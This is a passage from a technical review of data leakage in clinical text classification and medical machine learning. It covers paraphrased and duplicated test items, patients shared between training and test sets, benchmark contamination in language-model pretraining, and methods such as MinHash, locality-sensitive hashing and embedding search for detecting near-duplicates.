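| Neural network | 42.7% | 22.4% |

The first method can only repeat what it has stored, so its fall from 31.6 to 0.3 percent shows how much of the random test a plain lookup could solve. The neural network lost almost half of its accuracy and ended up less accurate than the vector method. Both splits used about 80 percent of the questions for training, so a smaller training set is unlikely to explain the drop.

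Min, Raghavan and Szolovits (2020), in *Advancing Seq2seq with Joint Paraphrase Learning*, repeated the comparison with a stronger network that could copy medical terms from the question. Its accuracy, averaged over four splits of each kind, was 85.2 percent with random splits and 54.7 percent with unseen wordings. Unfamiliar words caused many of the errors. For example, doctors may write that a patient was "considered for" an illness when they mean diagnosed with it, and a model that has not seen this usage may misinterpret the question.

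The random splits also hid a real difference between methods. Min and colleagues trained another version of the network to recognize and generate paraphrases as well as to translate questions. This raised accuracy by 9.1 points with unseen wordings but by only 1.3 points with random splits, because the test wordings were already familiar. Leakage had the opposite effect in Hammad and Rababah's study, where it made XGBoost look much better than logistic regression.

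Rawat, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering*, studied a different task, in which a model marks the answer in a passage from a note. They split the notes so that none appeared in both the training and test sets. They then trained a clinical version of BERT twice, once with all question templates and once without the templates used in the test, and used the same test questions both times. F1 here measures how many words the marked answer shares with the correct one. They also used questions they had built from MADE, a collection of notes about drug side effects.

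| Questions and passage length | F1, all wordings in training | F1, test wordings absent |
|---|---|---|
| emrQA, one sentence | 82.3 | 74.8 |
| emrQA, paragraph | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| MADE, one sentence | 73.7 | 70.2 |
| MADE, paragraph | 66.9 | 65.0 |

The drops are smaller than in the translation task, perhaps because answering depends largely on reading the passage. Some of each drop may come from having less training data rather than from unfamiliar wording. Removing the test templates shrank the emrQA training set from 198,118 questions to 133,589, and Rawat and colleagues did not train on a random sample of the smaller size for comparison. A model that also received medical categories and learned to predict the logical form reached 79.9 on unseen wordings of the one-sentence emrQA questions, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

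In all three studies, the stricter split put each wording in either the training set or the test set, but left other wordings of the test questions in training. The results therefore show only how much seeing the exact wording helped. Measuring how much the paraphrases helped would require removing every version of each test question from training. For mental-health posts, that would mean removing the whole lineage group.

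Whether the remaining overlap counts as leakage depends on how people will use the model. Doctors ask the same kinds of questions repeatedly, so a new wording of a familiar question is a realistic test. *EHRSQL* (2023), a later benchmark of questions about hospital databases, uses the same design, with every question type in all parts of the split but no paraphrase in more than one part. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026) does this too and adds a harder test on four question types absent from training. This reasoning does not apply to a new patient's post, because the training data will not normally contain a reworded copy of it with the right label.

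### Rephrased test items in language-model training

A language model's pretraining data may include a test text before any researcher splits a dataset. Silcock and colleagues cite a finding that up to 14.4 percent of the test items in some standard benchmarks appear word for word in C4, a large collection of web pages. They also describe how GPT-3's developers removed training texts that shared 13 consecutive words with a test item. A copy escapes that check if every thirteenth word is changed, which takes seven changes in a text of 100 words.

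In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a relatively small model, with 13 billion parameters, on rephrased benchmark items. It then scored about as high as GPT-4, a much stronger model, on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Checks for shared runs of words did not reliably detect the rephrased items. The experiment shows that paraphrases alone can produce a very high score, but because the researchers added them deliberately, it does not show how often this happens by accident.

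The evidence for medical exams is mostly indirect. In *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss 20 studies that tested models on licensing exam questions or included such questions in larger benchmarks. Many past questions are online, so they consider it likely that models were trained on them. They could not check this because none of the models they reviewed had a complete, publicly available training dataset. They make an argument about how to interpret exam scores and do not measure overlap or its effect.

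These findings do not transfer directly to text classification. An exam question has one fixed answer, which often appears beside it online, so a model can memorize the two together. A patient's post or a hospital note may appear in pretraining data without a label. But some public medical texts are published with their labels. MTSamples, for example, shows the specialty of each report on its website, and the web pages used for pretraining may include both. This could affect even studies that do no training on MTSamples, such as the one by Posada and colleagues, but it is unknown whether it raised their score.

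The models of Boulila and colleagues provide a weak test of whether exposure to test posts without their labels raises scores. RoBERTa-base was pretrained on general web text, while MentalRoBERTa was also pretrained on mental-health posts from Reddit, which could include some of the test posts. Over three training runs each, their average macro-F1 scores on the clean split were 0.822 for RoBERTa-base and 0.832 for MentalRoBERTa. Individual runs of RoBERTa-base differed by up to 0.036, so the gap could be chance. MentalRoBERTa could also score higher because it was trained on more writing about mental health, even if it memorized none of the test posts.

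## How much does it matter if the same patient appears in training and test data?

Two notes about the same patient often repeat the same history, medicines and phrasing, even when neither is a copy or altered version of the other. If one is in the training data, the other is in the test data, and both have the same label, a model can classify the test note correctly by recognizing the patient, without having learned anything about the condition. The same can happen with several posts by one author or several interviews with one speaker.

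### How a model can recognize the person instead of the disease

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide because one of the healthy people is slower than one of the patients, so a model would be right about half the time on people it has not seen. But suppose each person is recorded ten times, and nine of those recordings are in the training set. The model can then learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and it will classify each person's remaining recording correctly.

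In medical notes, an unusual combination of details can identify a patient in the same way. Suppose only one patient in the training set is a retired beekeeper with one kidney, and all her notes have the label "depression". A model that has learned to associate these details with the label can give her next note the same label, even if that note is about a sprained wrist.

The effect should be largest when each patient has many notes, the notes all have the same label, and there are few patients to tell apart. The more notes each patient has, the more test notes will have a related note in training. In *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 3,695 Chinese progress notes about only 66 patients, an average of 56 notes each. They kept each patient's notes on the same side of the split,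 because a random split would have put other notes about almost every test patient in the training set.

The effect of patient overlap depends on the label, because recognizing a patient helps a model only if the patient's identity predicts the label. A diagnosis of diabetes applies to all of a patient's later notes, but a fall or a rash may appear in only one. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 53 of the 66 patients had at least one positive note, but only 11 percent of all notes were positive, so knowing who the patient was would help fairly little in predicting the label of any single note.

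To study the number of people, Saeb and colleagues simulated measurements with the formula

$$y = a\beta + bu + cv + d\varepsilon$$

Here *β* is 1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person. The random value *u* is fixed for each person, *v* changes from record to record, *ε* is common to everyone, and the constants set the strength of each part. With few people, a larger *b* made new people much harder to classify but barely affected the score under a random split, because the training set already contained records of nearly everyone. The gap between the two kinds of split shrank as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, since individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

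Saeb and colleagues found the same pattern in real phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting or climbing stairs. Under a random split, the error was about 2 percent no matter how many people they included. When no person appeared in both the training and test data, and half the data was used for training at a time, the error was 27 percent with two people and 9 percent with 30. Each person did all six activities, so sharing people between training and test data can raise a score even when the label varies within a person, because the model can learn how a particular person climbs stairs.

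### A test on notes about drug side effects

Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, checked how shared patients affected the scores of models that decided whether a primary care note described an adverse drug event. They randomly split 1,085 notes about 998 patients from Manitoba, Canada, into 868 for training and 217 for testing. Eighteen patients had notes in both sets, each with one note in the test set.

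Katz and colleagues removed those 18 notes from the test set and scored nine models again. F1 rose by 0.53 to 1.95 points, and the best model went from 72.5 to 74.5. If the models had benefited from training on the same patients, their scores should have fallen.

The 18 notes were probably harder to score well on. Only 4 of them (22 percent) were positive, compared with 34 percent of the others, and F1 tends to be lower when positives are rarer. Three of the nine models relied on general language models that had not been trained on any of these notes, so they could not have recognized a patient. Their F1 rose by 1.35 points on average, compared with 1.18 for the six trained models. If shared patients had helped the trained models, removing those patients should have raised their F1 by less than it raised the F1 of the other three. It did, but the difference of 0.17 points is too small to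 be evidence, because a single note changes F1 by about a point in this test.

The study found no inflation from shared patients, but it could hardly have detected any. If a model that classifies 75 percent of notes correctly recognized all 18 shared patients and labelled their notes perfectly, its overall accuracy would rise by only about 2 points. The 95 percent confidence interval around the best model's F1 was much wider, at 19 points.

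Recognizing the patients would not have helped the model much, because each label described a single visit. Only two patients had positive notes in both the training and test data. For the other two positive test notes, the patient's training notes were all negative, so a model that copied the training label would have misclassified them.

The comparison would have been stronger if the test notes had stayed the same. Katz and colleagues could have kept all 217 notes and retrained the models without the other notes about the 18 patients, much as Mu and colleagues did with duplicate tweets. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) uses a similar design for retinal photographs, where a random split can separate a patient's two eyes. It trains models on both kinds of split and scores them on the same test images.

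Many collections of notes may have as little overlap as this one. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, a review of studies that mostly used random splits, reports medians of 838 training documents and 606 training patients. That suggests one or two documents per patient in a typical study, although the medians don't show the large differences between studies.

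### Repeat speakers in dementia interviews

Dementia datasets repeat patients more often, and a patient's label usually stays the same. DementiaBank, a common source of transcripts, contains picture descriptions by people with and without dementia. *Multimodal Inductive Transfer Learning for Detection of Alzheimer's Dementia and its Severity* (2020) reports 497 descriptions from 267 people, some of whom came back for several visits. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020) warns that earlier studies had not fully separated speakers between training and test data, so a model could learn a person's way of speaking from one session and use it to classify the next. The paper introduced ADReSS, a smaller dataset drawn from DementiaBank with one recording from each of 156 people.

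Mahajan and Baths (2021), in *Acoustic and Language Based Deep Learning Approaches for Alzheimer's Dementia Detection*, rebuilt two text models with reported accuracies of 83.8 and 88.2 percent on DementiaBank. On ADReSS, accuracy dropped to 72.9 percent. They consider repeat participants in DementiaBank the most prominent reason for the drop.

But the two datasets differ in other ways that could also explain the drop:

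- ADReSS has roughly a tenth as many transcripts, which makes it harder to train a neural network.
- Half of the people in ADReSS have dementia. The collection described in *Enriching Neural Models with Targeted Features for Dementia Detection* (2019), on which the 88.2 percent is based, has 1,049 transcripts from people with dementia and 243 from healthy people. Always answering "dementia" would be right about 81 percent of the time.
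- According to *Augmenting BERT Carefully with Underrepresented Linguistic Features* (2020), only people with Alzheimer's disease did DementiaBank's other speaking tasks, which the study behind the 83.8 percent had included. A model could have identified those transcripts by the task.

The ADReSS result is also imprecise. The test set has 48 people, so 72.9 percent means 35 correct answers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 59 to 83 percent. The drop is a good reason to distrust the older scores, but we can't tell from it how much repeat speakers raised them.

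Cutting transcripts into pieces increases the overlap. *Augmenting BERT Carefully with Underrepresented Linguistic Features* divides 473 descriptions into 5,103 utterances and labels each with the speaker's diagnosis. With about 11 utterances per description, a random split would leave almost every test utterance with others from the same description in the training data. *Reformulating NLP tasks to Capture Longitudinal Manifestation of Language Disorders* (2023) states that its test utterances are new but their speakers may not be. *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* (2025) is stricter, keeping all of a speaker's data from DementiaBank and ADReSS on the same side of the split because the same person can appear in both datasets.

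### Authors who post more than once

*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) keeps each user's posts together when splitting the data, because those posts share a writing style, a vocabulary and the user's risk status. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much shared authors raise a score.

The overlap can be large even when most people post rarely. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) used 143,497 posts from anxiety forums by 86,880 authors. If every author had written one or two posts, 79 percent of the posts would be by authors who wrote two. A random split with 70 percent for training would then put the author's other post in training for about 55 percent of the anxiety posts in the test set. But one other short post gives a model much less to learn from than 55 other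 notes about the same patient, so this overlap might add little to the score.

Utsa split the data by author and reports an F1 of 89.3 percent. But half of the data consisted of control posts from general forums, and these posts lacked consistent user identifiers, so it is unclear how the split could have kept the same author from appearing in both training and test data. Utsa also cites research in which having the same authors in both sets inflated scores by 5 to 10 points. That figure comes from authorship tasks, where the aim is to recognize a writer's style, and it may not apply to anxiety classification.

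### Why shared patients matter more in medical scans

The clearest measurements come from medical images. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and highlighted an experiment by Yagis and colleagues on brain MRI scans, each of which consists of many parallel images called slices. Their model was 94 percent accurate when they split the slices at random between training and test data, but only 66 percent accurate on the same dataset when they kept each person's slices together.

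Two other studies made similar comparisons. Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, used heart MRI scans from 45 patients. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, used optical coherence tomography, which builds a detailed image of tissue from very thin slices.

| Scans and task | Accuracy, slices split at random | Accuracy, people or scans kept apart |
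|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, Alzheimer's disease | 94% | 66% |
| Heart MRI, four disease groups | 97.9% | 53.2% |
| Eye tomography, three classes | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Breast tomography, cancer or healthy | 97.8% | 93.5% |

The heart figure of 53.2 percent is uncertain because that test set contained only four people, one from each disease group. Tampu and colleagues suggest that the breast score fell so little because the task was easier, which left less room for inflation.

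Glavaški and Velicki also trained their model to identify which of the 45 people a slice came from, and it was wrong 1.5 percent of the time. Its error rate for the four disease groups, also with a random split, was 2.1 percent. The model could therefore have achieved nearly all of its accuracy on disease by identifying the patient.

Young and colleagues found a similar pattern across 44 studies. The 27 that clearly kept each person's data from appearing in both the training and test sets reported accuracies from 66 to 90 percent, and the six with a high risk of leakage reported 95 to 99 percent. This is weaker evidence than the experiments provide, because the studies used different data and some counted as high-risk for other reasons, such as having no held-back test set.

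Shared patients should usually matter less in text than in scans. Neighbouring slices of a scan show almost the same tissue (in the breast scans they were about 18 micrometres apart) and come from the same session, with the same machine noise and body position. Two notes from the same patient may be written in different months by different doctors about unrelated complaints. Most of their wording usually differs too, as Cohen and colleagues found. The closest equivalents to neighbouring slices in text are probably daily hospital notes with long pasted passages and the nearly identical sentences that come from the same document in AIMed.

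### Is it always right to keep patients apart?

Saeb and colleagues argue that if a model will diagnose new patients, researchers must test it on people who are not in its training data. They reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions and found that 28 had split the records without regard to which person they came from. Among the studies with usable figures, the median error was 5.6 percent when the same people appeared in both training and test data and 13.0 percent when they did not.

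Max Little, a mathematician who had reviewed the paper, disagreed with this advice. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out his objections, a view from the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb and colleagues.

Little accepts that models can confuse identity with disease, but argues that records from one person can be similar without depending on each other. Repeated throws of a loaded die, for example, favour the same number but do not influence one another. If a dataset is like this, a random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as the usual theory of cross-validation requires. Putting each person's records in only one set breaks that requirement, because the typical values of people in the test set may be missing from the training set, and the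 model could then score too low. In Parkinson's voice recordings, Little found almost no correlation between a person's successive records, but large differences between people.

Little also warns that a grouped split can give false reassurance. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can separate the two groups by signs of age, and it will still score well on new people from the same study. Little recommends trying both kinds of split and looking for the cause of any large difference.

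Saeb and colleagues reply that if data from a small group of people are split at random, a model could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose. Nose length identifies the person, and the training set contains that person's diagnosis. They agree that keeping each person's data in only one set does not solve every problem, particularly if researchers keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results.

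The answer depends largely on whose records the model will classify. Little's argument holds for further records from people already in the dataset. A new patient may differ from all of them, and a random split does not test how well the model performs on such a patient. A tool meant for new patients will encounter the mismatch that Little criticizes, so the test should include it. Little's point about age still applies, because no split can remove a difference present throughout the dataset.

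Little's concern about unreliable estimates also matters when there are few patients. Jiang and colleagues had only ten patients in their test set, eight of whom had at least one positive note. Their best model had an F1 of 0.727 for individual notes and 0.889 for patients. The published patient-level precision of 0.8 and recall of 1.0 mean that the model flagged all ten patients, so a program that flagged everyone would have had the same patient-level F1.

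Varoquaux and Saeb and colleagues both make an exception for tools that monitor patients whose earlier data they were trained on. For example, a clinic might want software to find new signs of confusion in its dialysis patients' weekly notes. The software could reasonably learn that one man's notes always mention his poor memory, so another mention is not a new sign. A suitable evaluation would use notes through June for training and notes from July for testing. A random split would still be wrong, because the software could be trained on notes from July and tested on notes from May.

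Even a split by date can make a task too easy if the label does not change. If a patient's earlier notes are labeled "diabetes", a model that gives a later note the same label may only be repeating a diagnosis the clinic already had. *Large Language Model as a Universal Clinical Multi-task Decoder* (2024) describes a similar problem in predicting death in hospital. Every record from one admission has the same outcome, so earlier records in the training set can reveal the label of later ones. The paper therefore splits the data by date but keeps each admission whole. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) rejects splits by date because they leave the same people in both training and test data, and separates patients completely. Separating patients is right for a model that will be used on new patients, but it would not show how well the clinic's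 software works for existing ones.

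## How can leakage be detected in a dataset or a published study?

Someone who has the data can search it for related records and test whether the model's score depends on them. A reader who has only the published paper must rely on what it reports about the data and the order of the steps. The searches below run from the quickest to the most thorough, and even those that take minutes can reveal a serious problem. For example, a count of distinct texts shows that fewer than half of the 4,999 rows in the MTSamples file are different reports.

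### Matching identifiers and exact copies

The easiest check is to look for patient numbers that appear in both the training set and the test set, then do the same for authors and source documents. This misses a patient who has different numbers at two hospitals, or a person who posts from two accounts. It also wrongly matches unrelated patients if two merged collections each number their patients from 1.

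Public collections can contain the same material under different names. *bioLeak* (2026) presents an audit program, tries it on gene-expression data from several studies, and reports more than 20,000 pairs of nearly identical samples. Some pairs probably came from one patient who was in more than one study, so holding out a whole study for testing does not guarantee that the test data are independent of the training data.

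Many public text files have no patient or author IDs. Boulila and colleagues could not check for shared authors because their merged file had lost its author names and posting times. Sometimes the original source still has this information. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) matched the images in a public brain-scan dataset to an older collection that lists the patient for each image. Of the 233 patients in that collection, 209 had images in both the training and test sets.

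If no source can supply the identifiers, nobody knows whether the split leaks. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of time series, marks each split as leaking, clean or unknown. A split counts as clean only if the documentation rules out shared subjects, or if each record is a separate event or object with no known grouping.

The next check finds exact copies. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. Because one extra space changes the code, the researcher first converts all texts to lower case and removes punctuation and surplus spaces. Replacing every number with the same symbol would also match the two asthma notes of 3 and 4 May from the earlier example. But it would match "haemoglobin 7.1, feels tired" with "haemoglobin 14.2, feels tired" too, although only the first patient is anaemic.

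*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* reports the size of each group of exact copies, whether the copies have different labels, and how many test records also occur in training. The label check is worth adopting for text because it would have exposed the conflicting specialties in MTSamples.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

A search for near-duplicates has to compare texts with each other, which is slow in a large dataset. The random split that Boulila and colleagues audited had 26,228 test records and 209,820 training records, or 5.5 billion possible pairs. MinHash makes each comparison faster by shrinking the texts, and a second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids most of the comparisons. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a data-mining textbook, introduces the approach by treating each text as a set of shingles. MinHash then works as follows:

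1. Cut each text into shingles, such as all runs of five words.
2. Use a hash function to give every shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle.
3. Keep only the smallest number in each text.
4. Repeat this with other hash functions (Boulila and colleagues used 128) and store the smallest numbers in order. This list is the text's signature.

The sentences about a patient who "denies" or "reports" chest pain show why this works. They have nine distinct shingles between them and share three. Each of the nine is equally likely to receive the smallest number. Both sentences keep the same number if a shared shingle receives it, but their numbers differ if it goes to one of the other six, since only one sentence contains that shingle. The probability of a match is therefore 3/9, which is the Jaccard similarity. The share of matching positions in two signatures estimates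 that similarity. For a pair with a similarity of 0.8, 128 positions give a standard error of about 0.035.

Locality-sensitive hashing sorts the signatures into buckets so that only texts in the same bucket need to be compared. Leskovec (2025), in slides for a Stanford course, describes cutting each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers. Two texts share a bucket, and become a candidate pair, if all *r* numbers agree in at least one band.

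Suppose two texts have a similarity of *s*. Each number in their signatures matches with probability *s*, so all *r* numbers in a band match with probability *s*^*r*. A band fails to match with probability 1 − *s*^*r*, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The probability that the search finds the pair is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

A signature of 128 numbers can be cut into 16 bands of eight or 32 bands of four, for example:

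| Jaccard similarity | Found with 16 bands of 8 | Found with 32 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 99.98% |
| 0.8 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 99.99% | nearly 100% |

The probability rises most steeply near a similarity of (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), which is 0.71 for the first setting and 0.42 for the second. With 16 bands, the search misses about 5 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. With 32 bands, it misses almost none of these pairs but produces many more candidates. The program can then calculate the exact similarity of each candidate pair and discard those below the threshold.

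Without that second step, a loose setting can merge unrelated texts. Silcock and colleagues searched 10 million newspaper articles using 15 bands of two, a setting that finds 76 percent of pairs with a similarity of only 0.3. They found an average of 11.55 copies of each reproduced article, compared with 6.3 in their hand-labelled data, so many of the extra copies were probably false matches.

Like any shingle comparison, MinHash misses reworded copies and overlapping chunks. A search for a single long run of shared words would find the chunks, but it would also flag every pair of notes that share a standard sentence.

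Templates also cause false alarms with MinHash. Suppose two patients' notes contain the same 100-word description of a normal examination, but one ends "Still smokes every day" and the other "Has never smoked tobacco". Their Jaccard similarity is 0.92, although they have opposite labels in a study of smoking.

Some researchers count shared templates as leakage. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents and treated two completed copies of the same form as near-duplicates. The task is to classify each document by type, which the form itself reveals. The same reasoning applies to medical reports sorted by specialty, but it is weaker for smoking status, where the label depends on the words that differ. Also, if the model will be used on future notes from the same hospital, those notes will contain the same template, so a test without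 it would be unrealistic.

### Searching by word weights and by meaning

A cosine search on word weights finds many copies that shingles miss. The usual weight of a word in a text is

$$w = n \times \log\frac{N}{d}$$

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the text, *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *d* is the number of texts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every note has a weight of zero, while a rare drug name has a high one. For each test text, the program finds the training text with the highest cosine similarity.

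The search tolerates scattered synonyms, but it misses a paraphrase in mostly new words and flags unrelated posts about the same medicines.

A sentence-embedding search can find paraphrases. It uses a neural network trained to turn each text into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The search can also match texts written independently, because two people may describe the same illness in similar terms.

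Silcock and colleagues (2022) compared methods for finding copied articles in old newspapers. Hashing scored 73.7 out of 100. An encoder scored 70 before it was trained on pairs of copied articles and 91.5 afterward. Adding a second network that reads two articles together raised the score to 93.7. Learned similarity therefore beat hashing by a wide margin, but only after training on examples of copying, which most medical researchers will not have. The encoder also read only the first 512 tokens of each article, which would leave out most of a long discharge summary.

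The trained encoder also outperformed hashing on another collection. Silcock and colleagues searched a large set of online news for near-duplicates of 7,132 texts from a reading-comprehension test. The encoder found 519 and hashing found two. In a sample of the encoder's matches, about 3 percent were wrong. Hashing found so few partly because its settings were strict, with ten-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8.

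The two kinds of search can complement each other. In Boulila and colleagues' clean split, the embedding search missed only three of the test posts that the shingle search had flagged, and it found 94 others. Many of the closest matches were reposts with a long identical opening and a different ending. However, the embedding search takes more computing time.

### Tracing altered texts to their originals

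The most thorough way to search is to trace each altered text to its source. If the file marks the altered records, a program can match each one to its most similar original. Boulila and colleagues did this and found 50.2 percent overlap, compared with the 29.1 percent flagged by the shingle search.

If the file does not mark altered records, a researcher can link every pair of records whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treat all connected records as one group. This search should cover the whole dataset, not just pairs that cross the split. Two altered versions may be too different to match each other but still be grouped because both match the original.

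Such chains can also connect unrelated records. If note A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in the same group even if A and C have little in common. Duong and colleagues therefore looked through every group of ten or more images. In Silcock and colleagues' search of online news, 27 groups contained more than 1,000 articles, and many of these were templates for items such as medical reports and obituaries. The researchers left such large groups out of their count of duplicates.

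### Choosing a threshold by inspecting pairs

A threshold that worked in one study may not work in another, especially with embeddings. In *A multi-layer similarity approach for analyzing ADHD symptomology and assessment methods*, Shamsi, Hussain and Zaman (2026) applied two encoders to the official symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and set each threshold near the top 1 percent of similarities. For the nine symptoms of hyperactivity and impulsivity, the threshold was 0.47 with a biomedical encoder and 0.67 with a general one, and no pair of symptoms passed both. A cosine of 0.90 can therefore mean different things with different encoders. A percentile threshold adjusts for the encoder, but it flags the most similar pairs even in a dataset without any copies.

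A better way is to draw pairs from several ranges of similarity, both above and below the likely threshold, and judge whether the two texts in each pair share a source. The researcher can then calculate precision and recall over pairs instead of labels to see how well each possible threshold works.

Larson and Leach judged 1,472 pairs in this way and found 403 true matches. They chose thresholds that gave a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 82.9 percent. At these thresholds, 35.2 percent of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The true figure is probably higher, because the thresholds miss about one matching pair in six, and recall was measured only on pairs that had passed a rough first search, which excludes any copies that search overlooked.

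The pairs just below the threshold deserve as much attention as those above it. Duong and colleagues inspected 130 pairs that their program had accepted and found no unrelated scans. They also inspected 40 pairs that it had narrowly rejected, and most were copies or neighbouring images from the same examination. Checking only the accepted pairs would have made the search look almost perfect.

In a typical clean dataset, most test texts are moderately similar to some training text, and very few closely match one. In Boulila and colleagues' clean split, the median test post had a similarity of 0.74 to its closest training post, and only 1 percent of test posts scored above 0.87. A second cluster near 1.0 would have suggested that some test posts were copies of training posts.

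### An ADHD study that removed the overlap and tested again

Shamsi and colleagues also checked whether similar wording had raised their scores. They trained models on symptom descriptions from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and tested them on the items of a questionnaire for parents and teachers. One model picked out the items about ADHD, and a second sorted those into inattention and hyperactivity.

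Questionnaires often borrow the manual's wording, so the researchers removed the 12 of 47 items (about 26 percent) that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to a training sentence. They then scored the same kinds of models on the remaining items.

| Second-stage model | Correct with all items | Correct without flagged items |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 17 of 18 (94%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Support vector machine | 16 of 18 (89%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
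| Logistic regression | 15 of 18 (83%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The error counts, which follow from the published percentages, explain why the three scores moved in different directions. The random forest made one error both before and after six items were removed from the test set, and logistic regression made three. Their accuracy fell because they had classified all six removed items correctly. The support vector machine's accuracy rose because one of its two errors was among the removed items.

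Shamsi and colleagues conclude that leakage did not drive the results, because resampling the test items showed no statistically significant change. But a test with only 12 items could hardly have shown one. Each error changes the accuracy by 8 points, and a result of 11 out of 12 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 62 to almost 100 percent. The resampling results are also hard to interpret, because the average accuracy of logistic regression was about 94 percent both before and after the removal, although the model had scored 83 and 75 percent on the actual items.

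### Tests that use the model's score

Comparing scores with and without flagged records, as in the ADHD study, is the easiest test because it needs no new training. However, removing records also changes how hard the test set is to classify. Flagged records may be short, standardized texts that any model would classify correctly, and the remaining ones may come from a different source.

Duong and colleagues found that this comparison can understate or overstate the effect of leakage. Their first duplicate search missed mirrored and rotated images, so many "clean" test images had copies in training, and the comparison suggested that leakage had raised accuracy by less than half a point. After a better search, only 87 of the 1,600 test images had neither a copy nor another image from the same patient in training. Their fine-tuned models were right on at least 98 percent of the images with copies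 but on only 30 to 37 percent of these 87. Most of that gap did not come from leakage, because 74 of the 87 images came from a source missing from the training images for their tumour type.

To get a fair estimate, the researchers trained the same models on two splits and compared their answers on the same images. The first split prevented overlap between training and test data only for the duplicates found in the first search. The stricter split also did so for the newly found copies and for all images of the same patient. Accuracy was generally 3 to 8 points lower with the stricter split. The drop was concentrated in images that had a copy or another image of the same patient in training under the first split, while accuracy on other images changed little on average. This makes leakage a much more convincing explanation than a change in difficulty. The same design would work for notes or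 posts.

Elangovan and colleagues grouped test texts by their similarity to the training set. Higher accuracy in the more similar groups can also point to memorization, although the groups may differ in difficulty as well.

Another quick test is to run a nearest-neighbour classifier. If it scores close to the study's best model, the test texts closely resemble training texts, or the classes are very easy to separate. Repeating the test with a grouped split helps to show which explanation is right. For example, the template lookup on the *emrQA* questions failed almost completely once the test questions had new wordings.

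Random labels provide an even clearer test if the patients or lineage groups are known. The researcher gives each group a random label, trains the model on these labels and scores it on the study's original split. Because the labels have no medical meaning, the model can beat chance only by recognizing members of the same group. The score shows how easily the model can exploit the overlap between the training and test sets, but not how much it did so with the real labels.

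Finally, a test on data from elsewhere can reveal a problem that every split of the original dataset shares. Larson and Leach collected about 1,000 newer documents from other sources. Models that used the text lost 3 to 4 points on them, while models that used only the page image lost up to 28. Overlap alone cannot explain such different losses, and the image models had probably learned the look of the old scans. The outside data also need a duplicate check. One of the collections that Duong and colleagues used to trace their images contained many images from another.

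Correcting a dataset can raise scores. After Larson and Leach removed duplicates, corrected wrong labels and fixed several other faults, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher. Better labels can raise a score by more than removing duplicates lowers it, so the effect of each correction needs to be measured separately.

### What to look for in a published paper

A reader without the data can start by checking the order of the steps in the methods section. If the texts were balanced, augmented or cut up before they were divided into training and test sets, the two sets almost certainly overlap. If the section is vague, public code can show whether the resampling command comes before the splitting command.

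The number of records is often just as informative. Suppose a study added records to each of the 40 specialties in Pottipati and Polamreddy's collection until it matched the largest, which has 1,105 reports. The 5,013 original reports would become 44,200 records, and a 20 percent test set would contain 8,840 records, more than the whole original collection. If the paper does not state the size of the test set, a reader can often find it by adding up the entries in the confusion matrix, the table that compares the model's labels with the correct ones.

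The same table may show equal class sizes in the test set. In this example, the hospice class would have about 221 test records, although only six hospice reports exist. Equal class sizes alone do not prove a mistake, because researchers sometimes balance a test set by leaving out records from the common classes, but doing so reduces the total number of records.

A paper on clinical notes should also state how many patients the notes came from and whether any patient has notes in both the training and test sets. If it reports 5,000 notes from 400 patients and describes only a random split, nearly every test note probably has another note about the same patient in training. For online posts, the equivalent figure is the number of people who wrote them.

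If a nearest-neighbour or word-count model reaches 99 percent alongside a large neural network, the cause may be copies, a shortcut or an easy task. A large gap between models can also be suspicious if those that memorize well score far above those that do not, as XGBoost did under Hammad and Rababah's faulty procedure.

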